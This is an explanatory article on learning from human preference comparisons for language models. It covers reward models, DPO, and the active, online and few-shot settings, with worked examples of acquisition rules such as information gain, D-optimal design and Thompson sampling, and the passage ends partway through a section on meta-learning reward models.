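# Active, few-shot and online learning from human preferences: how the settings differ and how to compare them

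## Learning from comparisons and the three settings

Preference learning trains a model on people's choices between its outputs. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred one more likely. For language models, this is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers apply it after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and to imitate sample answers. They use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether a summary is good or a reply is helpful.

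Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores in early experiments, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Both findings favour asking people to choose between responses instead of scoring each one. The drawback is that someone has to read the prompt and both responses to give an answer that carries at most one bit of information. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human judgements to train a summarizer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the approach to larger models and released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons.

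Three lines of research try to learn human preferences from fewer comparisons. In the active setting, the learner chooses which comparisons to ask for; in the few-shot setting, it has only a few items to learn from; and in the online setting, it updates as items arrive. These settings overlap, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how a single comparison changes a model.

### From a choice to a score

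Stiennon and colleagues used posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a twenty-year-old asks for advice on his first date. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach, and he wonders what to bring. One model's summary mentions the girl and the beach and includes his question about what to bring. Another model's summary leaves out the girl but mentions the cycling, his nerves and that this is his first date. If a labeler prefers the second summary, the record contains only the post, the preferred summary and the rejected one. It doesn't include the labeler's reason or how close the choice was.

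To learn from many such records, an algorithm needs an assumption that links choices to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a score s, and the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

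If A and B have equal scores, the chance that A is preferred is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, 88% if it scores two points higher and 95% if it scores three points higher. If A scores one point lower than B, the chance is 27%.

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shift their scores so that the human-written reference summaries average 0. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 88% of the time, even if no one has compared A with C. This is useful when labels are scarce, but the model can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

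The Bradley-Terry formula also allows for inconsistent answers, which are common. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of a subset of comparisons. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accordingly treat the formula as a model of how a noisy labeler generates answers.

Nobody knows the true scores, so a second neural network estimates them. This is the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a copy of the summarizer: they added a new final layer that outputs one number, and trained the result so that preferred summaries get higher numbers than rejected ones. For each comparison the training loss is

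loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function from the formula above. Suppose the reward model already puts the preferred summary one point ahead. The loss is then 0.31. If it has the pair the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the push on the two scores is 2.7 times as strong (0.73 against 0.27). A comparison that confirms what the reward model already predicts therefore teaches it little, which is the fact that active methods try to exploit.

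### From scores to a policy

Once the reward model is trained, the process can continue for a while without new human labels. The model in training, called the policy because it is a rule for producing responses, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

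Left alone, this procedure goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on the sort of text it saw in training. Both teams therefore subtract a penalty from the score:

R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y | x) is the probability of that response under the current policy, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is 0.1, the penalty is half a point for a response that is 148 times as likely under the current policy as under the starting model. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

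Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its text close to what the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their style tasks, where labelers judged only style.

The penalty slows the policy's drift away from familiar text but doesn't stop it. A policy that improves a lot will eventually write responses quite unlike those the labelers compared, and the reward model will then have to score text unlike its training data. One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current responses. The settings differ largely in how often this is considered necessary.

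### DPO, the route without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method follows from a few lines of algebra.

Take any scoring function r and ask which policy maximizes the average score minus the KL penalty. The answer has a known form: the best policy gives each response its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned this equation round to express the score through the policy:

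r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), the rescaling constant, since computing it means summing over every possible response. But Z depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but probabilities which the policy and the starting model can supply:

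loss = −log σ( β · log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) )

The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model. A response's implicit score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the start of training. With β at 0.1, two responses differ in score by 1 if, for example, the preferred one has become about 148 times as likely and the rejected one about 148 times less likely. For a response of 100 tokens (the word fragments in which these models write), this means changing each token's probability by only about 5% on average.

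Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update has more weight when the rejected response's implicit score is higher relative to the preferred one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

DPO began as an offline method, meaning that it trained on comparisons that were all collected beforehand. But its loss requires only a preferred and a rejected response, regardless of who wrote them or when, so DPO can be used in any of the three settings, as can a reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

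### The three settings as Nguyen and colleagues define them

In *Make The Most of Prior Data*, Nguyen, Nghiem and colleagues (2022) compare active, online and few-shot learning for summarization. Their summarizer goes through a document sentence by sentence and decides which sentences to keep. They pretrain it on documents with human-written summaries, then train it on preferences about new documents. In every setting, the summarizer produces two summaries of a document, an annotator picks the better one, the reward model trains on that choice, and PPO updates the summarizer before the next interaction. The annotator in the experiments was a program that compared each summary with a reference text. The settings differ in how documents enter this loop.

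In active learning, the learner starts with a pool of unlabeled documents. At each step, it selects the documents predicted to be most informative and requests feedback on them. The rule for selecting documents is called an acquisition rule, and there are many kinds.

In online learning the documents come one at a time from a stream, and the learner may not choose among them.

Few-shot learning also takes documents from a stream without choosing them, but the stream stops after at most four. The summarizer keeps producing summaries of these documents and getting feedback on them, so four documents can yield more than four comparisons, one for each new pair of summaries. Nguyen and colleagues believed they were the first to examine this setting in preference learning. They used up to 320 documents in the other two settings and reported gains from their method in all three.

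Their reward model represents documents and summaries as points in a common space and scores a summary by its closeness to its document. Instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula, they train the model until the preferred summary is closer to the document than the rejected one by a fixed margin. The settings do not depend on which formula turns choices into scores.

"Few-shot" has another common meaning, easily confused with the first: the system has only a few answers from each person. It must adapt to a new user, whose tastes differ from the average labeler's, after a handful of comparisons. A reward model with one score per response cannot do this by itself. If half of all users always prefer the short summary and half always prefer the long one, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives both summaries the same score, which matches no user's preference. The system needs a part that varies from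 person to person, and data from earlier people or tasks so that a few answers are enough to set that part. Kaufmann and colleagues point to meta-learning, which trains a model in advance to adapt quickly, as one technique for transferring learned preferences to new tasks.

So Nguyen and colleagues count documents, while work on new users counts comparisons. A method that shines with forty judgements on four documents has shown nothing about four judgements from a stranger. (A third use, few-shot prompting, puts worked examples into the prompt and changes no parameters at all.)

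### Four choices behind three names

Each setting combines choices that a designer could make separately: who picks the item, how many items there are, which model wrote the responses, and when the model updates.

Online learning has the most confusing vocabulary of the three settings. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives definitions worth adopting. In offline training, the starting model writes all the responses and the annotator compares them all before the reward model and the policy are trained. Periodic training repeats this in rounds. In each round, the policy from the last round writes new responses, and the reward model and policy are retrained from their starting points on all the comparisons collected so far. In online training, the reward model and the policy both take a small step after every batch of comparisons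 and never start over. In the paper, each batch held 64 comparisons and each periodic round held 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons.

Older papers use these terms differently. Stiennon and colleagues said they had moved to the "offline setting", meaning that they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining on the accumulated data. That is periodic training in the terms above. Nguyen and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues as early work on online learning. Ziegler and colleagues did gather labels while the policy trained, but they retrained the reward model from a fresh start only 19 times after the first fit, so their method falls between periodic and online. Nguyen and colleagues use "online data" for the new documents in all three of their settings, including the active one.

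The table gives the definitions. The document counts come from Nguyen and colleagues, and the comparison counts come from Asghari and colleagues. "Open" means that the name does not specify the choice.

| Setting | Who picks the item | How many items | Which model wrote the responses | When the model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The learner, from a pool | As many as the label budget allows; up to 320 documents | Open; the current policy in the summarization study | After each answer or batch |
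| Online | The stream | No fixed end; up to 320 documents | Usually the current policy | As feedback arrives |
| Few-shot (few items) | The stream | At most 4 documents, with repeated feedback | The current policy | After each answer |
| Few-shot (new person) | Open | A handful of comparisons | Open | Open |
| Periodic (reference point) | Usually the developers, in advance | Large rounds, such as 25,600 comparisons | The policy from the previous round | Between rounds |
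| Offline (reference point) | The developers, in advance | The whole dataset, such as 200,000 comparisons | The starting model or any other source | Once, after collection ends |

As the columns show, the three names describe different properties of a method. "Active" specifies who chooses the comparisons, "few-shot" specifies how many there are, and "online" specifies when the model updates. In Nguyen and colleagues' usage, "online" also means that the learner cannot choose its comparisons. If an active method and an online one perform differently, the difference may therefore reflect both who chooses the comparisons and when the model updates.

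The third and fourth columns also differ, even though people often say "online" for both. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use separate terms for them. Training is offline if it uses a fixed dataset and online if it keeps gathering new interactions. It is off-policy if the responses came from elsewhere and on-policy if they came from the current model. For example, a chat service that shows its users pairs of responses from last month's model and trains a new model on their choices every hour has online updates but off-policy responses.

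Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the third column by degrees. They keep one copy of the model for training and another for generating responses, and they copy the training weights to the generating copy after every s training steps. At s = 1, the responses always come from the current model. If the weights are never copied, all the responses come from the starting model and the training is offline. They ran DPO at both extremes and at s = 5, 10 and 100. The training copy changes at every step in all of these runs, so s controls only how far the generating copy lags behind. They could vary s freely because a reward model or an automatic checker supplied the feedback at once. With human labelers, people would have to answer new questions every few steps if s were small.

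### What each setting asks of data collection

Offline training is the easiest to organize. Labelers can work in parallel and at any time without holding up a training run, and other teams can reuse the dataset afterwards. Ziegler and colleagues note that collecting labels offline makes the training process much simpler. But the responses in the dataset never get better than those of the starting model or other source that wrote them.

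Periodic training refreshes the responses but repeats earlier work. Suppose the label budget, the total number of comparisons allowed, is spread over eight equal rounds. The first round trains on one eighth of the data, the second on two eighths, and so on, which adds up to 4.5 times the training of a single offline pass. With sixteen rounds, it is 8.5 times. Asghari and colleagues update the existing models incrementally to avoid this growing burden.

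Online training avoids the restarts, but training and labeling then have to keep pace with each other. Ziegler and colleagues decided in advance how many labels they wanted at each point in training, with three quarters of the labels due during training scheduled to arrive by the halfway mark. They paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule, and kept at least 1,000 questions open with the labelers to make pauses less frequent. Labelers can also end up waiting for training. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, each interaction took about three minutes of training on Reddit posts and about one minute on US bills, on a single graphics card. They concede that this is not really real-time and suggest training while the person reads.

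Active learning adds a step before each question, because the learner has to score the candidate questions before it can pick one. The developers need a pool of candidates and labelers who will answer in several rounds, because a learner that must submit all its questions at the start can't use early answers to choose later questions. The resulting dataset is also a skewed sample, because its questions were selected for how uncertain one particular model was about them at the time.

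In few-shot learning, collecting the labels is trivial. The hard part comes beforehand, in finding prior data to make up for the missing labels and choosing training settings, which nobody can tune on four documents.

### Systems that mix the settings

Since the choices are separate, real systems combine them. *Online AI feedback* trains online but doesn't look for informative pairs to ask about. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes it, the current policy writes two responses, another language model picks the better one, and a DPO-style update follows. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) divides earlier work with online feedback into methods that explore passively, as online AI feedback does, and a method by Dwaracherla and colleagues that has the opposite combination. Their method uses uncertainty to guide its questions,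 but it improves only the reward model and leaves the language model unchanged.

Asghari and colleagues give the fullest example of a system that is both active and online. Prompts arrive in batches of 64. For each prompt, the current policy generates 16 responses, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 extra output heads that each estimate the responses' scores, and the system selects the pair on which these estimates disagree most. A simulated annotator, which is a reward model built on a much larger language model, chooses the better response in that pair. The system then updates the reward model and the policy, so a slightly different policy responds to the next batch.

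They also ran a version that draws its pair at random from the sixteen responses. It uses the same prompts and batch size as the active version and nearly the same update rules, so the two differ mainly in the first column of the table. Their output layers also differ a little, because the active version needs extra heads. Moving from offline to periodic training changes two columns together, since new rounds bring both fresher responses and later labels.

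Even the active version chooses only the responses. The prompts come in a random order fixed beforehand, and Asghari and colleagues leave choosing them to future work. Nguyen and colleagues' active learner instead chooses the document, and the summarizer's two summaries of it form the pair.

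## The case for choosing which comparisons to ask

Advocates of active learning argue that some comparisons teach a reward model more than others. If the model gives one of two summaries a 95% chance of winning and the labeler picks that summary, the update is a tenth as strong as for a pair the model had rated even. Under random selection, pairs like this become more common as the model improves, because it already predicts more of the answers. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compare them to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength.

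Advocates propose asking for the comparisons whose answers will change the model most. According to the slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, this could cut annotation costs by 80%. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* that well-chosen questions could lead to superhuman ingenuity sooner, perhaps by decades.

*APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018) learns a user's taste in summaries of news documents by asking the user to compare pairs of summaries. Earlier methods for learning from a user's preferences needed hundreds of thousands of questions in other language tasks, even with a simulated user who never made a mistake. Gao and colleagues saw two causes. The older methods mostly asked about pairs with a large predicted quality gap, which quickly separates good summaries from bad ones but takes many rounds to find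 the best. They also used each answer for only one update. APRIL instead asks a small number of questions, 10 or 100 in the tests of its selection rules, and uses the answers to fit a Bradley-Terry ranking of possible summaries. Reinforcement learning then trains the summarizer against that ranking for as long as necessary, without keeping the user waiting. APRIL beat the older approach with simulated and real users, but it changed both the choice of questions and the reuse of answers, so the result doesn't show how much the choice alone contributed.

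### One active round

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) applied active selection to DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. In one task, a model with 805 million parameters summarized Reddit posts. Each round went as follows.

1. **Generate.** The program draws 2,048 posts at random, and the current policy writes two summaries of each.
2. **Score.** The acquisition rule gives every pair of summaries a number.
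3. **Select.** The program keeps the 128 pairs with the highest numbers.
4. **Label.** An annotator, here the language model GPT-4, picks the better summary in each of the 128 pairs.
5. **Update.** Training goes back to the starting model and runs DPO on all the comparisons collected so far.

The method uses more computation to reduce the number of labels it needs. The policy writes 4,096 summaries to obtain 128 comparisons, and fifteen of every sixteen pairs never reach the annotator. Each round restarts from the starting model, so this is periodic training with very small rounds. Muldrew and colleagues accepted the drawbacks of restarting to isolate the effect of the acquisition rule.

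Other systems ask about every prompt and choose which responses to compare. Dwaracherla and colleagues ask one question per prompt and choose its two responses from 100 candidates, which form 4,950 possible pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) takes its candidates from 30 language models, so its learner can choose among responses of very different quality. That range matters for some of the rules below.

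### Telling ignorance from a tie

The simplest acquisition rules look for uncertainty in a single model. One of them scores a prompt x by the policy's entropy, the average of −log π(y | x) over the responses y that the policy would write:

H(x) ≈ −(1/N) · Σ log π(yₙ | x)

Muldrew and colleagues estimated the policy's entropy for each prompt from N = 8 sampled responses. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many different responses. Selecting prompts by entropy doesn't require response pairs, so it can filter prompts with little compute at the start of a round. But a prompt may have high entropy just because there are many good ways to answer it, and entropy doesn't measure which of them people prefer. In their tests, selecting by entropy alone did about as well as random selection.

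Preference entropy measures something closer to the goal. If p is the predicted chance that A beats B, then

h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits when p is 90% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The rule therefore selects the pairs for which the reward model puts p closest to 50%. Shen and colleagues credit this rule to Muldrew and colleagues, whose entropy formula instead measures how spread out the policy's responses are.

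A prediction of 50% can have two causes, and preference entropy does not separate them. To do that, a learner needs several reward models that all fit the past comparisons but may differ elsewhere. Such a collection is called an ensemble. Take two pairs of summaries:

- For the tied pair, every member of the ensemble gives A a 50% chance.
- For the disputed pair, half the members give A a 90% chance and half give it 10%.

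The average prediction is 50% for both, so both have the maximum preference entropy of 1 bit. One way to tell them apart is to measure the variance of the members' predictions:

V = (1/(M − 1)) · Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

where M is the number of members, pₘ is the prediction of member m and p̄ is the average. The variance is 0 for the tied pair and about 0.16 for the disputed pair in a large ensemble. Dwaracherla and colleagues call the rule that picks the pair with the highest variance "infomax", and Asghari and colleagues use ensemble disagreement in a similar way in their online system.

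The other way is to compute the expected information gain, which subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction:

I = h(p̄) − (1/M) · Σ h(pₘ)

For the tied pair this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the disputed pair it is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Before the labeler answers the disputed question, each half of the ensemble is equally likely to be right, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the labeler picks A, Bayes' rule favours the half that predicted A by nine to one, and 0.47 bits remain. If the labeler picks B, it favours the other half by the same ratio, so either answer removes 0.53 bits. Answers to the tied question remove no uncertainty, however many labelers give them, because the members of the ensemble all agreed on the probability of each answer.

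*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced this rule as Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It aims to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which may number in the millions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) derives the shortcut that makes the calculation practical. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a parameter setting after an answer is its earlier probability times the probability it gave that answer, divided by the average probability of the answer. The expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters can therefore be calculated from the predicted answers alone, and a comparison has only two possible answers. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the two terms of the formula favor comparisons where the average prediction is uncertain but each plausible model is confident by itself. In Stanford's wording,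 the model should be uncertain where a human can give a clear answer.

The rule works only as well as the ensemble. If every member predicts 50% because none has learned anything about this kind of text, the calculation will treat the comparison as a true tie. To prevent this, Dwaracherla and colleagues start the members from different random parameters and penalize them for moving away from those parameters during training, so that they keep disagreeing where there are no data. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes the full range of plausible reward functions as intractable to compute for nearly all reward models of this size, so an exact calculation isn't available.

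### D-optimal design

Statisticians had studied a similar problem long before language models: which experiments pin down a model's parameters fastest? To use their answer, Shen and colleagues treat only the last layer of the reward model as unknown. Each response becomes a list of features φ, and its score is a weighted sum of them. A pair is then described by the difference between its feature lists, x = φ(A) − φ(B), and the information that one comparison gives about the weights is

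p(1 − p) · x xᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted outcome is even, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. The matrix x xᵀ records which direction in feature space the question explores. D-optimal design chooses the batch whose summed information matrix has the largest determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights as much as possible. Stanford's slides give the value of adding one more pair:

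gain = log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix describing the current uncertainty about the weights, and xᵀΣx is the resulting variance of the score difference between A and B.

For the tied pair, that variance and the gain are both 0. For the disputed pair, predictions of 90% and 10% correspond to score differences of +2.2 and −2.2, which have a variance of 4.8. The gain is log(1 + 0.25 × 4.8), or 0.79. Half of this, converted to bits, is 0.57, close to the 0.53 bits above. The two values are close because D-optimal design approximates information gain. When the uncertainty about the weights is Gaussian, its entropy is half the logarithm of the covariance determinant plus a constant.

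The determinant also favours batches that cover different directions. After one answer to the disputed question, the variance in that direction falls from 4.8 to 2.2, and asking a near-copy would bring a gain of only 0.44. A learner that scores pairs one at a time and takes the top 128 could ask 128 versions of the same question. BatchBALD avoids this by calculating the information gain of the batch as a whole.

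Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. Three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters generated the responses, and published reward models simulated the annotators. D-optimal design, and a variant that also includes past comparisons in the determinant, trained the reward models that ranked responses best, and their results varied least between runs. Both did better with small batches and frequent retraining. BatchBALD was less stable, although it models uncertainty in more of the network. Shen and colleagues suggest that response quality is already close to a linear function of a large language model's features, so little is lost by treating only the last layer as uncertain. If so, this approach should do poorly when the features leave out what labelers care about.

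### Zhao and Jun's objection to the classical criteria

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design doesn't fit the problem, and neither does G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest variance of any prediction. Both criteria account for how wide the uncertainty about a pair is but not where it lies.

Suppose a lopsided pair has an estimated score difference of 3, with a plausible range from 1 to 5, and a close pair has an estimate of 0.2, with a range from −0.3 to 0.7. A rule that selects the widest range would choose the lopsided pair, even though its winner is already settled, because every value in its range is positive. The winner of the close pair is still uncertain. The factor p(1 − p) in the D-optimal formula reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If we treat the half-widths of the ranges as standard deviations,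 p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx is 0.18 for the lopsided pair and 0.06 for the close one, so the formula still ranks the lopsided pair higher.

Zhao and Jun therefore score each pair by how far its range would have to shrink to exclude zero:

remaining uncertainty = half-width − |estimated difference|

The value is 2 − 3 = −1 for the lopsided pair and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the close pair. The greedy algorithm always asks about the pair with the highest value.

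They also analyse label complexity, the number of labels needed to get the winner of every pair right with high probability. For a second, more elaborate algorithm, they prove a bound whose leading term is

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of (variance of z under λ) / (true difference of z)²

where z is a pair and λ is the share of labels that goes to each pair. The best allocation thus gives more precision to pairs with small true differences. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case and didn't become tighter when the pairs at hand were easy. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit for any method that is reliable on all such problems. Their leading term exceeds it by at most a constant factor, which depends on the largest true score difference: about 1.2 if that difference is 2, and about 19 if it is 5. The full bound has further terms, including the cost of a warm-up phase.

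The greedy rule can need far fewer labels than the G-optimal rule. Suppose d pairs share no features, so an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. The true difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. The G-optimal rule cycles through all the pairs until the hardest is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule drops each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

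The assumptions are strict. Scores must be exactly linear in the features, no pair may be a true tie, and the learner must be able to repeat a question and get an independent answer. The elaborate algorithm must also repeat all its selected questions at the end, because the guarantee doesn't hold for answers that influenced which questions came next. The greedy algorithm has a proof only for the simple case above. In tests on dialogue data, it predicted preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including D-optimal design. When the trained reward models had to pick the best of eight responses, its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over some other rules, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

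The deeper disagreement is about whether the goal is good responses or an accurate reward model. Settling a pair with a true difference of 0.01 takes about 100 times as many labels as settling one with a difference of 0.1, yet choosing the wrong response does less harm. Someone who only wants good responses could leave such pairs unsettled. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than find a winner, since one that identifies the best of three responses may still get the order of the other two wrong. They leave open how much a better reward model improves the policy.

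### The pair that trains the policy

All the rules since preference entropy aim to improve the reward model. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax may refine the score of a response that earlier answers have already shown to be poor. They prefer double Thompson sampling, which concentrates on responses that might be the best:

A = the response with the highest score under a randomly drawn ensemble member
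B = the response with the highest score under another random draw

If both draws give the same response, the learner repeats the second draw until it gets a different one. After a set number of failures, it picks the second response at random. Responses that no ensemble member ranks first are rarely chosen. In the experiments, this rule reached a given quality with fewer questions than infomax. It also outperformed Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with high predicted scores but ignores uncertainty.

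Muldrew and colleagues went in another direction. Later papers are inconsistent about their method: Melikidze and colleagues list it under uncertainty-based selection, and Shen and colleagues describe both a rule that seeks even pairs and one that seeks the largest difference. The formula in the 2024 paper is clear. It scores a pair by

|r̂(A) − r̂(B)|

where r̂ is DPO's implicit score, and it picks the pairs with the *largest* margins. These are the questions whose answers the policy predicts most confidently.

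Choosing comparisons with large predicted margins seems to contradict the argument for active learning. It assumes that the policy is often wrong. If the policy predicts that A wins with probability p, and people really choose A with probability q, the average push on the score difference is q − p. A prediction of 50% can be off by at most 50 percentage points, while a prediction of 95% can be off by 95, so a large margin leaves room for a large correction. But if the predictions are accurate, the average push is zero, and the comparisons only confirm what the policy already predicts.

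Muldrew and colleagues checked the pairs their rule selected and found many confident mistakes. The first round brought no advantage, as expected, since every implicit score is zero before training. After that, the rule raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. With 512 comparisons, the trained summarizer beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, against 56% with random selection, according to GPT-4, which had also supplied the training labels.

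Melikidze and colleagues seek large gaps for a different reason. They build on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between two training responses matters more than how good either one is. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) changes one word of the earlier rule:

A = the response with the highest score under a randomly drawn ensemble member
B = the response with the *lowest* score under another random draw

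DeltaUCB uses confidence bounds instead of random draws. It picks the pair that maximizes

σ( [r(A) + k · s(A)] − [r(B) − k · s(B)] )

where r is a response's average score across the ensemble, s is the standard deviation of that score and k sets the width of the bounds. In other words, it looks for the pair that would have the widest gap if A were as good, and B as bad, as the ensemble allows.

A small example shows how far these rules diverge. Suppose an ensemble has two members, and they score four responses to one prompt like this:

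| Response | Score from member 1 | Score from member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

Both members rate A and B as good and C and D as bad, but they disagree about the order within each group. The rules then select the following questions.

| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Preference entropy | A against B, or C against D (both average 50%) |
| Ensemble variance or information gain | C against D (0.72 bits, compared with 0.16 for A against B) |
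| Double Thompson sampling | A against B |
| Largest margin, DRTS or DeltaUCB | A or B against C or D (0.01 to 0.05 bits) |

Comparing C with D is the most informative for the reward model, but it is a poor training example for DPO because the update makes one bad response more likely at the expense of another. When A is compared with B, DPO will lower the probability of a good response based on an answer that could have gone either way. The reward model learns almost nothing from comparing A with C, but a policy at the start of training can still learn from it. That policy's implicit scores are all equal, so DPO gives the update a weight of 0.5, and the update almost certainly goes in the right direction.

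Melikidze and colleagues' results fit this account. Infomax did about as well as random selection for training reward models and worse than random for training policies with DPO, while DRTS and DeltaUCB did well at both. Double Thompson sampling trailed random selection in both uses, despite its success with Dwaracherla and colleagues, who used the labels differently. They used the reward model to pick the best of several responses, a task that depends on telling A from B, and never trained a policy on the selected pairs.

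Large-gap rules choose pairs whose winner is easy to predict, so paying someone to label them may be unnecessary. One baseline that Melikidze and colleagues tested uses no labels. It pairs a response from a very small Qwen 3 model with one from a much larger Qwen 3 model and assumes that the larger model wins. DPO policies trained on its data were slightly better than those trained on DRTS data, but reward models were much worse. A developer who only needs pairs for DPO may therefore not have to buy comparisons if a clearly stronger model already exists. The case for choosing comparisons carefully is stronger when the developer needs a reward model, or works in a specialist field where no pair of models has a known winner.

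## The case for adapting from a handful of comparisons

Few-shot adaptation reduces the number of new labels needed by reusing existing data, while active learning does so by asking better questions. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) argued that comparisons about opening windows and drawers should help a robot learn to open doors, because the tasks have a lot in common.

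Advocates make the same argument about people. Two users may want opposite things from a chatbot, but they tend to disagree about familiar matters, such as how long an answer should be or whether it should contain jokes. A system can learn these dimensions once, from many people. A new person then only has to reveal where they stand on each, which may take ten or twenty comparisons instead of thousands. (This is few-shot learning for a new person or task, a different problem from learning from four documents.)

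### Three types of user

Suppose earlier data contain three types of user. Between responses A and B, the first type chooses A with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.5 and the third with probability 0.1. When a new person arrives, the system gives each type a weight of one third.

The new person chooses A. Using Bayes' rule, the system multiplies each type's weight by the probability that someone of that type would choose A, which gives 0.30, 0.17 and 0.03, and then rescales the results to add up to one. It does the same after a second question, for which each type's probabilities are the same as for the first.

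| | First type (0.9) | Second type (0.5) | Third type (0.1) | Predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| After one choice of A | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 71% |
| After two choices of A | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 80% |

Two answers have nearly ruled out the third type. They also help predict this person's answers to other questions, because the system has records of how each type answered thousands of them. If the first type likes short responses, the system can predict that this person would prefer a short recipe, even though they have never answered a question about recipes. A learner with no earlier data would have only the person's two choices of A to predict from.

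### Meta-learning a reward model

Real tasks don't come sorted into types, so Hejna and Sadigh looked for a reward model that needs only a little training to fit a new task. They worked mostly with simulated robot arms, and each comparison was between two short clips of a robot's behaviour. Earlier methods had needed up to 50,000 comparisons for some of these tasks. To find such a model, they used an algorithm called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML).

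1. **Collect.** For ten known tasks, each in 25 variations, the program draws 6,000 pairs of clips per variation and labels them with the task's known reward function.
2. **Practise.** For each old task i with comparisons Dᵢ, it takes one training step from the current parameters ψ:

   ψᵢ = ψ − α · ∇L(ψ, Dᵢ)

   where L is the Bradley-Terry loss and α is the step size.
3. **Improve the starting point.** It then changes ψ to reduce the loss that remains after that step, added up over the old tasks:

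   ψ ← ψ − β · ∇ Σ L(ψᵢ, Dᵢ)

4. **Adapt.** On a new task, whenever answers arrive, it returns the reward model to the starting point and trains it briefly on all the answers so far.

Ordinary pretraining would reduce L(ψ, Dᵢ), the loss *before* adapting, and so would favour parameters that compromise between the tasks. MAML can produce parameters that fit none of the tasks well, as long as one adaptation step gives a good fit for each.

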